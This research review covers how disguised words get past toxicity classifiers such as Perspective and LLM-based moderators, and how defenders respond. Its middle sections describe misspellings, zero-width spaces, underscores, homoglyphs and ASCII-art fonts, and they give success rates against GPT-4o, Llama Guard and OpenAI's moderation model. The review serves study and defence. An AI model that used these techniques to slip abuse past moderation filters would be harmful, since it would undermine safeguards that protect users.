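Most of the 2017 examples soon stopped working. Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same nine misspelled comments in 2018 and got scores between 0.38 and 0.94. The comment with "idiiot" rose from 0.20 to 0.94, almost as high as the correctly spelled version, and the one with "Mo.ron" rose from 0.13 to 0.64. Ye, Le and Lee retested both in 2022 for *NoisyHate* (2023) and got 0.88 and 0.86. They also retested a sentence with a misspelled swear word from the study by Gil and colleagues. Its score rose from 0.07 to 0.55, still below the thresholds that many sites use.

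It is hard to tell from these numbers what Jigsaw had fixed. The developers may have trained Perspective on the published examples, trained it on misspellings in general, or changed the model for other reasons (they described a redesign in 2022). *Something Just Like TRuST* relays the complaint that Jigsaw sometimes updated the service without notice, which makes earlier findings questionable. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point. The score for the correctly spelled "idiot" comment also rose, from 0.84 in 2017 to 0.95 in 2018, so a misspelled comment's score could have risen even if Perspective had not become better at recognizing misspellings.

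A rise from 0.20 to 0.94 is too large to be explained by a general drift in scores, so Perspective had become better at detecting these particular disguises. But in the same year that "idiiot" stopped working, removing the spaces between words and adding "love" worked on all nine comments.

Researchers also looked further into comments such as "you're not an idiot". *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) is about shielding Perspective against negation.

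### Underscores and look-alike letters

Kahu and Ahuja tested disguises on a much larger scale, with 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015. They used Perspective and HateSonar, a free program that labels text as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their paper appeared online in 2025, but its most recent references are from 2019 and it describes a class project, so the tests are probably about as old as those by Gil and colleagues. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Perspective performed in its last years.

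The researchers altered either the words that contributed most to Perspective's score or the spacing of the whole tweet. They then counted how many tweets dropped from "toxic", which they defined as a score above 0.66, to a lower category. Swapping letters worked on 31.2% of the tweets, and adding invisible zero-width spaces worked on 46.9%. Replacing the visible spaces with underscores worked on 78.5%, and removing them worked on 79.8%. Kahu and Ahuja point out that one would expect changes to visible spaces to be effective against a model that uses them to divide text into words. HateSonar was more resistant, but underscores still worked on 67.2% of the tweets.

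The paper's headline figure is 86.8%, for underscores combined with what the researchers call leetspeak, though their substitutes are mostly homoglyphs from Cyrillic and other alphabets rather than digits. The figure also includes the roughly 7% of tweets for which Perspective returned no score. It instead returned a message that it needed more training data for "this language", presumably because so many of the letters weren't Latin. This counts as evasion if a site publishes comments without a score, but not if it holds them for a moderator, since the disguise then draws attention to the comment.

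The weakest part of the study is its evidence that people could still understand the disguised text. Kahu and Ahuja showed examples to their classmates, who all agreed that the hateful meaning was intact, but did not run a larger test with readers. The classmates were watching a presentation on disguised hate speech, so they knew what to look for.

### Letters drawn with other characters

All the disguises so far leave the message in a line that a program can read from left to right. ASCII art doesn't. It uses ordinary keyboard characters as small marks in a larger picture, as in this letter T:

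```
#####
  #
  #
```

A person sees at once that the number signs form a T. A classifier receives five number signs, a line break, two spaces, another number sign and so on, and can't connect that sequence to the letter T unless it works out which marks are above each other. A word drawn this way has no misspelled letters to correct, because its letters aren't in the text.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, built ToxASCII, a benchmark of 7,046 samples that renders 26 toxic phrases in 271 fonts. They used 269 existing fonts and designed two more, one that builds the letters from a model's special control markers and one that fills them with harmless text. They tested nine language models instructed to act as moderators and three dedicated moderation systems. They also tried some simpler disguises on the same systems. The table gives the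 attack success rate, the share of toxic texts that a system labelled non-toxic, for four of them.

| System | Misspelling | Split words | Look-alike characters | Positive words added | ASCII art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 48% | 28% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 72% | 60% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 92% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 0% | 4% | 20% | 100% |

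Berezin and colleagues had checked that every system recognised the phrases in plain spelling. Eight years after the "idiiot" example, misspellings still got past Perspective about half the time. Adding words was much less effective at evading detection than in 2018, although the earlier test also joined the words together. Of the four systems, Perspective was the hardest to fool with added words, but GPT-4o, a general language model, handled misspellings, split words and look-alike characters far better than the three specialised systems. Its instructions to label borderline messages as toxic may have contributed.

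The figures for the simpler disguises are rough. They are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each disguise was tested on about 25 texts, so a single text changes a result by about 4 points. The paper's category for look-alike characters, "homoglyphs", is also broader than its name, since the example given, "Y0u are an 1d10t", is leetspeak.

ASCII art succeeded 100% of the time against the systems in the table but 0% of the time against Phi-3.5, a small language model from Microsoft. Phi-3.5 flagged the ASCII art because it labeled nearly everything toxic, including the 102 harmless phrases used as a control, and not because it recognized the letters. Berezin and colleagues therefore also report F1 scores. By that measure, both Phi-3.5 and the systems in the table did about as well on ASCII art as a program that always gives the same answer.

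The language models never wrote out the hidden phrase correctly when the researchers asked them to, and they often answered "hello" instead. Most could usually recognise text in a standard font as ASCII art, so a moderator could use them to hold such posts for review without decoding the phrase. But the models found the two custom fonts much harder to recognise.

The benchmark covers models from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced many of them. Berezin and colleagues also gave the models only text. They did not show the ASCII art as a picture to a model that can read images, which would be closer to what a person does. They did try two programs that convert images of printed text into characters, and both failed. They chose fonts that they found readable and don't report testing them on other readers.

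### How often do real users succeed?

None of these experiments can show how often real users get disguised insults past a filter, because none of them followed messages on a real site. The researchers began with texts that a classifier had flagged or that people had labelled as abusive, changed them, and counted how many got through. Calculating the success rate of real users would require knowing how many disguised insults people post and how many of those stay up. The second number is difficult to get from a filter's records, which don't mark the insults it missed.

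Most users also have less information than Hosseini and colleagues, who saw an exact score after every attempt. Someone posting a comment normally learns only whether it appeared. However, the researchers mention that publishers could show commenters their scores as they typed. This was meant to encourage politeness, but it would also have let a determined user try different spellings until one worked.

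A low score doesn't guarantee that a comment stays up. In 2017 The New York Times planned to use Perspective for a first pass over its comments and leave the flagged ones to human moderators. On such a site, a disguised insult may avoid the moderators' queue, but readers can still report it. Gröndahl and colleagues add that their changes affect only the text and so don't interfere with systems that look at how a user behaves.

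Le and colleagues found in their search of news comments that people rarely use most of the misspellings that programs invent. Ye and colleagues therefore built their test set, NoisyHate, from misspellings that users had written on social media. They inserted these into comments from a public collection and kept 1,339 sentences after paid workers judged the results. They report that real misspellings could still fool Perspective and other models. These sentences are closer to ordinary use than "xuxks" is, but the people who invented the spellings didn't write the comments, and nobody knows whether those people's own posts got past filters.

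## How have defenders answered disguised words, and at what cost?

When a filter misses "1d10t", its developer can clean up the text before filtering it or change the filter itself. Both approaches catch insults that used to get through, but they can also wrongly flag innocent messages. Researchers have measured these new errors much less often than the improvement in catching insults.

### Turning disguised text back into plain text

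Normalisation converts disguised text to a standard form before the filter checks it. A simple program might put everything in lower case, delete invisible characters, change "1" to "i" and "0" to "o", and close up the spaces in "i d i o t". The filter then receives "idiot". Because the filter itself doesn't have to change, even people who don't control it can use this method.

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google’s language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, ran comments through a program of this kind before Perspective scored them. The program searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike characters, stray punctuation and repeated letters, and replaced each match with the plain word. They tested it on 24 comments that had scored above 0.6, such as "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots", and generated 1,000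 disguised versions of each at two strengths. The milder setting produced spellings like "!d10ts" and the stronger one "i;;d-I0t_5".

Without this help, Perspective's average score fell to about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder setting and 22 at the stronger one. With it, the average stayed within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the milder setting and 20 at the stronger one. The largest remaining drop was 0.26, but every comment's average score would still have met a threshold of 0.7.

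The test favored the program, though, because Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano had built its word list from the same 24 comments, scoring every word and keeping those above 0.5. The program didn't handle swapped letters or letters built from several characters, and processing time nearly doubled. All the disguised comments were toxic to begin with, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the program would find an insult in an innocent comment.

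Removing spaces turns "i d i o t" back into "idiot", but it also turns "this hit" into "thishit", which contains a swear word. A music fan who writes "I love this hit" then runs into the Scunthorpe problem, even though neither word contains anything offensive. A developer can reduce these errors by joining only runs of single letters, but then "id iot" gets through. Replacing digits with letters causes similar errors. If 4 can stand for "a" and 5 for "s", as in the lists that Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano used, "room 455" also contains a mild swear word.

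The same study tried deleting negated insults from comments to correct Perspective's high scores for them. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%, and the shortened "If they voted for Hilary they are" scored 25%. This worked for most of the comments, but only for insults on the list used. Perspective seems to have improved slowly on negation. Its scores for the negated comments fell between February and September 2017 but generally stayed above 50%, and *Not-in-Perspective*, published in 2026, reports no significant improvement since the 2017 attack.

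### Choosing the right correction

A list of insults helps little when a misspelling could stand for several words. "Stupd" could be "stupid" with a letter missing or "stud" with a letter added. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, used the surrounding words to choose between such candidates.

Their program first checks each word against a vocabulary of words that occur more than 100 times in a collection of English Wikipedia text. If a word is missing, the program lists the valid words that need the fewest single-character changes to reach it. It then compares the embedding of each candidate with the embeddings of its neighbours. For a window of *p* words on either side, it calculates a distance *d*ₚ, which is small if some weighted combination of the neighbours' embeddings comes close to the candidate's. It adds up the distances for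 four window sizes, giving less weight to the wider ones:

`D = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + d₄/4`

The method chooses the candidate with the smallest total. In "the stu\*pid and stubborn administrators", the word "stubborn" suggests an unflattering description of someone's character. "Administrators", which is further away, suggests a word for people but is less help in identifying which one.

Gong and colleagues took 2,380 comments that Perspective had scored above 0.5 and misspelled the most toxic word in each, using at most two changes. Their program restored 84.0% of the words correctly, while three existing spell checkers restored 71.3%, 47.6% and 32.3%. One of these changed "ahte groups", a misspelling of "hate groups", to "ate groups", a mistake that context should prevent. The program also did best on spam, with 78.6%. Misspelling the most telling words had cut the accuracy of a simple spam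 filter from 98% to 72%.

But the program only corrects words that aren't in its vocabulary, so it would leave "garage" alone when the writer meant "garbage". It also treats any unusual name or new slang as a mistake, and may replace it with a common word that changes the meaning. For tweets, Gong and colleagues had to add a list of internet slang to the vocabulary, and someone has to keep such a list up to date.

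### Building pieces from bytes

Perspective's developers tried to make the classifier itself less dependent on correct spelling. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a model that processes text as bytes, the units in which a computer stores it, instead of using a fixed vocabulary of words or fragments. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and the Cyrillic "о" takes two.

The model looks up an embedding for each byte and then tries out several ways of grouping neighbouring bytes, in blocks of one, two, three or four. Suppose a comment begins with "idiot". For the letter "o", the four candidate blocks are "o", "io", "ot" with the following space, and "idio". The model gives each block a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the blocks in those proportions. With invented weights, the result might be

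`0.1 × [o] + 0.2 × [io] + 0.1 × [ot ] + 0.6 × [idio]`

where the brackets stand for the embeddings of the blocks. Training adjusts the scoring, so the model learns which groupings are useful. Finally, it merges neighbouring positions, which leaves the later stages with half as many to process.

If the writer changes "idiot" to "idi0t", only the blocks that contain the zero change, so "id" and "idi" stay the same. The model also doesn't replace the whole word with an "unknown" entry. However, the bytes don't show that a zero looks like an "o", so the model can only learn that from examples.

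To test this, the developers disguised comments from CivilComments, a public English collection, by giving each letter a set chance of being replaced. An "a" could become "4", "@" or "/\\", and a vowel could disappear. They measured each model's AUC, which is how often it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. On undisguised comments, the byte model did about as well as the older Perspective model and two models with fixed vocabularies. When the developers replaced 10% to 50% of the letters, all four models got worse, but the byte model did best at every replacement rate.

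They then gave two of the models extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte model reached 86.0%, matching its result on undisguised text. A somewhat larger model with a fixed vocabulary, mT5-small, reached 84.5%, about two points below its result on undisguised text. Reading bytes helps, but the difference is only 1.5 points once both models have been trained on disguised comments. The developers say they didn't intend their random substitutions to represent what users really do.

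A model that reads bytes is slower than one that reads word pieces because the same text contains more bytes. The merging step, and removing half of the model's original structure after its initial training, made it fast enough for live use. On English comments from Perspective's traffic, the new model did slightly worse than one with a vocabulary tailored to such comments (97.7% against 98.2% on the same measure). It also could not reliably rate harmless Korean and Japanese sentences containing a word for "homosexual" as less toxic than toxic sentences without that word.

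Jigsaw launched the model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on the older models, so the redesign did not initially help with English comments containing disguised words such as "idi0t". The developers planned to move the existing languages to the new model later.

### Training on disguised examples

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled disguised texts to a classifier's training data. In the toy classifier with a weight for each word, a few abusive comments containing "idiiot" would give that spelling its own high weight, but "idiiiot" would still be unknown. Larger models can generalise from one misspelling to another, but it isn't obvious how far.

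*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, a program that generates disguised texts. It replaces each word in turn with a marker for "unknown" and measures how much the classifier's score changes. Starting with the word that changed the score most, it then tries misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms until the classifier labels the text harmless. It worked on about 99% of toxic comments against two classifiers trained on a large set of online comments, and on 72.2% of offensive or hateful tweets against a third. In one example, changing "idiot" to a cruder insult in "The village idiot" lowered the toxicity score from 93% to less than 0.1%. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 87%.

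Training the tweet classifier on ToxicTrap's own output reduced the program's success rate from 72.2% to 11.2%. Bespalov and colleagues also trained a version on texts from five other attack programs and none from ToxicTrap, which reduced ToxicTrap's success rate to 6.1%. Adversarial training can therefore protect against an attack that the classifier hasn't seen. The researchers suggest that the unseen attack shared underlying patterns with the other five, which is plausible, since such programs use the same few tricks with letters and synonyms.

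On unaltered tweets, this version's F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.685 and its recall from 0.71 to 0.64, whereas training on ToxicTrap's output alone caused no such drop. Some of the generated examples are also questionable. In a complaint about a band's arena tour, ToxicTrap replaced a swear word with "lousy", and the classifier then rated the tweet as harmless, as a reader might well do. If developers add that tweet to the training data with its old label, "offensive", they teach the classifier to flag mild complaints.

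*Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how well the training transfers, because it separates nine kinds of disguise. Six alter an insult's characters by inserting, removing, repeating, swapping, replacing or masking them. A seventh uses abbreviations. The last two leave the insult unchanged but put unrelated words or an introduction claiming some authority, such as "I am a scientist", in front of it. The researchers also disguised harmless comments in the same ways, so that a classifier couldn't treat any disguise as a sign of abuse.

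They then trained a separate classifier on each disguise and tested it on all nine. Half the comments were toxic, so a program that gives every comment the same label is right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy for five of the disguises.

| Trained on | Repeated letters | Swapped letters | Removed letters | Look-alikes | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 84% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
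| Swapped letters | 51% | 86% | 80% | 53% | 50% |
| Removed letters | 60% | 81% | 85% | 72% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 68% | 64% | 67% | 81% | 50% |
| Unrelated words | 58% | 56% | 62% | 51% | 91% |
| All nine disguises | 84% | 86% | 87% | 82% | 91% |

Adversarial training seems to cover new disguises that resemble the old ones, but to leave classifiers vulnerable to different kinds. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers can't generalise to unseen disguises is therefore a little too strong. A classifier trained on removed letters did almost as well on swapped ones, presumably because both break a word into similar fragments. But one trained on repeated letters was no better than guessing on nearly everything else, and training on altered letters didn't help at all when unrelated words came first. ToxicTrap's results fit this pattern.

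Existing systems did poorly on the same texts. Perspective's accuracy fell from 87% on the original comments to 65% on the disguised ones, and OpenAI's moderation model went from 84% to 63%. These drops are probably larger than they would be for ordinary disguised comments, because the researchers kept only texts that had already fooled a detector.

### Adding new disguises without forgetting the old ones

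Defenders can train a classifier on each new disguise, but this changes the same internal numbers that store what it learned before, so it can get worse at recognizing older disguises. In the study by Kang and colleagues, a classifier that learned the nine disguises one after another ended up with an average accuracy of 66%. Its accuracy was about 92% on the last disguise and 54% on the first.

Continual learning is meant to prevent this forgetting. The researchers' method, DynDetect, keeps some examples of each earlier disguise and mixes them into later training. It also penalises the classifier if its internal representation of these examples drifts. Average accuracy after training on all nine disguises rose to 83%, but the classifier still forgot some of what it had learned. For example, it recognised "eb tsupid" ("be stupid") after training on swapped letters, but missed it again after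 training on five more disguises.

Most of the same researchers extended this work in *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Before classifying a text, their system uses a large language model to infer what the text might mean and whether anything in it points to abuse. It combines the model's output with the original text, weighting the output according to how much the two differ. The researchers also train the classifier to rely less on features that don't help separate toxic from harmless text. ContiGuard reached 86.5% after learning all nine disguises, averaged over four learning orders.

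These gains are smaller when compared with a stronger alternative, which is to keep all the old examples and retrain the classifier on everything whenever a new disguise appears. In the 2026 tests, this scored 85.9%, less than a point below ContiGuard. ContiGuard fell to 82.0% when Kang and colleagues removed the language model's comments, and to 84.7% without its stored examples of earlier disguises, which DynDetect also keeps. It needs both to stay ahead of full retraining, though the language model contributes more. There is also some doubt about how severe forgetting is. For simply training on one disguise after another, the 2026 paper reports 79%, compared with 66% in 2024 for what appears to be the same order of disguises, although the figures for several other methods match exactly.

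Calling a large language model for every message takes time and costs money, so the researchers also tried using it only during training. That version of ContiGuard processed about 220 texts a second and still did well on NoisyHate, the collection of real users' misspellings by Ye and colleagues. Training took about nine minutes per disguise with a fifth of the data. But someone still has to notice each new disguise, collect examples and label them, and until then the messages get through.

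### Decoding code words

None of this helps much with a code word such as "music festival" for a protest, because the words are spelled normally. On veiled insults in ordinary words, Perspective's byte model had an AUC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, and a model with a fixed vocabulary did equally well. Emoji have their own bytes, and the byte model could learn how people use them. After extra training on abusive emoji, it classified 90% of a set of test sentences correctly, compared with 88% for the best earlier model.

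A program can look for possible code words by examining the words around them. It hides known words for a sensitive subject in real sentences and trains a language model to judge which other words would fit the gap. This is called self-supervised learning because the text provides the answers, so nobody has to label it. In the invented sentence "Police broke up the ___ and arrested twelve people", for example, "protest" fits. If a community keeps writing "music festival" in such places, the phrase becomes a candidate code word, though it may be literal, since police do sometimes break up music festivals.

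Large language models offer a shortcut because their training data already includes a great deal of slang. Fillies and Paschke, who sorted algospeak into seven strategies in 2024, also proposed using a language model to translate it back into plain language before moderation. This is a form of normalisation in which the model replaces a table of substitutions. Tests by Firoozfar and colleagues indicate that newer models are reasonably good at spotting coded language. However, recognising that a post is coded is easier than working out what it means, and a model is likely to miss a word that a community adopted after its training ended.

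Of the disguises in the nine-disguise test, abbreviations are the closest to code words. "BTM" for "bite me" keeps only three of the letters, so the reader has to know the abbreviation or guess it from context. Perspective's accuracy on abbreviations was 51%, about the same as chance. ContiGuard reached 81% with the language model's help, its lowest score on any of the nine.

### Half a percentage point of false positives

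A defence can catch many more insults and still not be worth using, because most messages are innocent. Suppose a site receives a million messages, 1% of them abusive. A new defence raises the share of abusive messages caught from 60% to 80%, but it also raises the share of innocent messages flagged from 0.5% to 1%.

| | Old filter | New filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages caught (of 10,000) | 6,000 | 8,000 | +2,000 |
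| Innocent messages flagged (of 990,000) | 4,950 | 9,900 | +4,950 |

For every additional abusive message it catches, the new filter wrongly flags about two and a half more innocent ones. If moderators spend 30 seconds checking each flag, the extra 6,950 flags take about 58 hours. If the site deletes flagged messages without checking, it removes 4,950 more innocent comments. The balance depends heavily on how common abuse is. With the same rates on a site where 10% of messages are abusive, the new filter would catch 20,000 more abusive messages and wrongly flag 4,500 more innocent ones, which many moderators would gladly accept.

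This makes it hard to judge defences from tests in which half the texts are toxic. ContiGuard's accuracy on undisguised text works out at about 89%. If its mistakes were evenly divided between toxic and harmless texts, it would wrongly flag more than 100,000 of the 990,000 harmless messages. An operator would raise the threshold for flagging messages to avoid that, but would then miss some of the disguised insults the defence was meant to catch, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many.

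### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the service on which researchers tested many disguises, will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It adds that its mission is moving on to new challenges. Jigsaw won't help existing users migrate, but it says various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

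Hartmann and colleagues worry more about measurement than about publishers' comment sections. Researchers had come to use Perspective as a common measure of toxicity, including in text written by language models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that frequent retraining had made old and new scores hard to compare, so studies that reused earlier scores to rank models may have reached wrong conclusions. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore the texts to check those results.

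Some known faults will also stay unexplained. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues report in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure such a bias but can't trace its cause, because Jigsaw never documented who rated the training comments or what instructions the raters received.

Errors in Perspective's scores have spread beyond Perspective. Developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, to label examples for other classifiers, and then to evaluate the resulting models. If it wrongly flags a dialect, text in that dialect is removed from the training data, and the finished model isn't penalized for the gap because Perspective also scores its output. Likewise, a disguised insult that Perspective missed could stay in the training data and go uncounted when a model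 repeated it.

To preserve part of the record, the researchers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available from their original sources. The researchers recommend using the archive only for comparison with past work. For new tests, they prefer human labels or classifiers whose inner workings are public and whose versions are recorded.

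The available replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reproduces Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but the company can change the model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be no better, but there is little evidence either way.

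They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, along with the rating guidelines. With the models, researchers could keep testing new misspellings, as they have since they tested "idiiot" in 2017. The archive holds scores only for texts already submitted.

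## Why do people write in algospeak, and does it work?

TikTok doesn't show users how its filter scored a video. They see only the number of viewers and sometimes a notice that the platform has removed the video. If few people watch, the filter may have reacted to a word, or the video may have been dull. People who use algospeak are therefore guessing what the filter detects, and some guesses are based on much better evidence than others.

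### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

People were altering words to get round social media filters years before anyone called it algospeak. In the early 2010s, some Instagram users shared posts that presented eating disorders as an acceptable way of life, and found each other through hashtags. Instagram banned searches for several of these tags and attached warnings to others. Users then changed the spelling, sometimes just by adding a letter to the end.

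*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied these communities through 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The title is an altered spelling of "thigh gap". The restrictions didn't break up the communities, and those that adopted altered tags became more active. According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, posts under the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders.

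The announcement's full title adds that banning words "makes it worse", which is more than these findings can show. The people who took the trouble to learn the new spellings may already have been the most committed or the most unwell. In that case, the ban separated them from everyone else without changing what they posted. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a similar community whose tags Instagram had not moderated.

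It also doesn't follow that platforms should leave such content alone. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users looked for support in similar ways, but weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, was associated with closed circles that amplified praise of anorexia. This is also only a correlation, since the platforms differ in many other ways. The Georgia Tech team suggested a middle course between a ban and doing nothing, in which Instagram could let people search for the tags but show them links to organisations that offer help, or suggest words related to recovery in the search box.

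*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) found that the altered spellings became more frequent over time across more than two million Instagram posts. It adds that unusual spelling can build solidarity and set a community apart from outsiders, which may be why some users kept the spellings. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later gave up hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A blocklist can't find a post that contains none of the relevant words, but other members of the community will also find it harder to search for.

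On Instagram, at least, users knew there was a filter. Anyone could search for a restricted tag, see no results, and try another spelling.

### What TikTok creators believed

By 2022, people were altering words on a much larger scale and with less information. The Washington Post article *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (Lorenz, 2022) described a "brand-safe lexicon" that users hoped would stop platforms from removing their posts or ranking them lower.

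That summer, Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed 19 creators about algospeak for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). They had collected 70 algospeak terms, searched for them on TikTok and contacted people who had used them. The creators they interviewed were aged 19 to 32 and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Fifteen lived in the United States, two in Britain and two in Canada, and 16 of the 19 were white.

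Most of them were acting on their own experience of moderation, not just on rumour. TikTok had removed videos by eight of the 19, temporarily stopped five from uploading, and banned three temporarily or permanently (some creators are counted more than once). The official reasons included harassment, dangerous acts, and nudity or sexual activity, but the interviewees thought TikTok's published rules allowed the subjects they had been discussing. One taught sex education, and another reviewed books and used an emoji to mention murders in novels. A queer creator said that TikTok always removed videos in which they used an anti-gay slur as a term of pride, citing hate speech.

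These cases look like false positives from a filter that ignores context and so can't tell a sex-education lesson from pornography. The creators had no control over the filter, so they changed their wording. Klug and colleagues agree that all the penalised content was harmless, but they relied on the creators' accounts, and TikTok might have described some of the videos differently.

The interviewees disagreed about hidden penalties. Five believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning that it had shown their videos to fewer people without telling them. Three others suspected that creators often blame a shadowban when a video does badly, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". All three had received official penalties and accepted that TikTok moderated videos, but not that it did so in secret.

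The sample can't show how common either experience is, because the researchers chose people who already used algospeak. This left out creators who discussed the same subjects in plain words and had no trouble, and any who had tried altered spellings and dropped them.

The linguists Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett also studied altered words on TikTok in 2023 and found that the words mostly concerned sex and sexuality, though some were offensive dog whistles. PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language*, a programme that draws on linguists' work, explains that TikTok publishes no list of banned words, so creators share guesses about what it will suppress. Even a wrong guess can spread, because avoiding a word takes little effort and any video that then does well seems to confirm the guess.

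Many people also use these words for other reasons. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), Calhoun says that "accountant" meant "sex worker" before TikTok existed, and that "unalive" has moved to Twitter. A New Statesman columnist (2023) found the move absurd, saying Twitter didn't care how its users phrased things. Other altered words express an opinion. In the University of Illinois interview, Calhoun mentions respellings of "Israel" that show the writer opposes its war in Gaza. Five of the 19 interviewees said their audiences found algospeak funny.

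### Two hundred thousand film summaries

Interviews can show why people alter words, but not how often they do it. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) counted altered words in the captions of 200,913 Chinese "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, at least 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China, usually with many more followers. The captions therefore probably reflect creators' fears about moderation on Douyin more than on YouTube.

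Film summaries suit this kind of study because they contain a lot of text and violence. The narrator also speaks the ordinary word while the caption shows the altered one, so a researcher can check what the creator meant. Software first read the captions off the video images. Zhao had trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, further on examples, and the model then picked out words that seemed altered and proposed the originals. Zhao checked every proposal and kept only those that could be confirmed, leaving a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. One is 精L, for 精灵 ("elf"), where the letter L replaces the second character. Another is "xianyi", the Pinyin spelling of 嫌疑 ("suspicion").

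About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only about 15% of the videos contained an altered word. In about 9% of videos, creators altered more than a tenth of the words that appear in the dictionary. Adding up Zhao's counts by topic gives about 3.3 million occurrences of these words, of which creators altered about 90,000, or 2.7%, so even the words they sometimes avoid usually appear in plain Chinese.

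| Topic of the original word | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.6% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

Moderators in any country would be cautious about most of these topics. The exception is the group that includes "most" and "first". China's advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and authorities have penalised many online merchants under it. Douyin tells sellers to avoid such words. Its vice president, Liang Li, has said that the restriction applies only to commerce and that many words are only rumoured to be sensitive. Creators altered words in this group more than 10,000 times anyway, mostly in videos that advertised nothing.

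Some companies help keep such fears alive by selling tools that flag risky words in a script before a creator posts it. Zhao restored a sample of captions to their original wording and ran it through two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51. The most common reason for flagging altered words was uncivil or violent language in one tool and advertising law in the other. But the tools are a poor guide to which words creators alter. Creators had left most of the flagged words unchanged, and the tools missed 110 of the 171 altered words in the sample. Zhao also points out that companies selling such tools have a commercial interest in finding risks.

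#### Why the count is a lower bound

The study counts only words in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters. It leaves out emoji, code words such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, and captions that split a sensitive word or skip it. It also leaves out the shortest abbreviations, because Zhao counted a word only if it kept a Chinese character, had at least three letters or was a full Pinyin spelling. For example, "bendan" would count as a disguise for 笨蛋 ("fool"), but "bd" would not. The study also misses any altered words that GPT-4o failed to detect, and Zhao doesn't estimate how many there were.

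The true amount of algospeak in these videos is therefore higher than the count. We can't conclude the same about Chinese social media in general, because Zhao chose film summaries partly for being likely to contain more algospeak than, say, videos of pets.

#### Videos with advertisements

Some creators interrupt a summary to promote a product for a company that pays them. Zhao found that the share of altered words was 1.26 percentage points lower in these videos, after allowing for caption length, audience size and differences between channels. Zhao had expected creators to be more cautious when they were being paid, since they had more to lose. A creator's numbers of followers and likes made no clear difference.

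Zhao repeated the analysis with only the 189 most frequently altered terms. In the text, Zhao reports a rise of 3.11 points for videos with advertisements, but the results table lists a fall of 3.11 points. The fall is more likely right, because Zhao also writes that the general trend stayed the same.

The decrease was limited to some topics. Zhao compared videos that contained advertisements with others that the same channels posted on the same day. In the advertising videos, creators altered 1.3% of words about the police, compared with 3.3% in the others, and 2.6% of words about poison and drugs, compared with 5.4%. But they altered "most" and similar words more often (3.0% versus 2.2%), as well as words about blood (3.4% versus 2.9%).

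The increase for "most" is easy to explain, because the legal restriction does apply in advertisements. It is unclear why creators disguised "police" less often, and Zhao doesn't claim to know. Perhaps sponsors disliked captions full of stray letters, or creators edited the paid videos more carefully. Only 498 of the videos, about one in 400, contained advertisements, so a few channels with unusual habits could have a large effect on the results. Zhao found no change in a channel's captions after its first embedded advertisement.

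### Removal, reach and income

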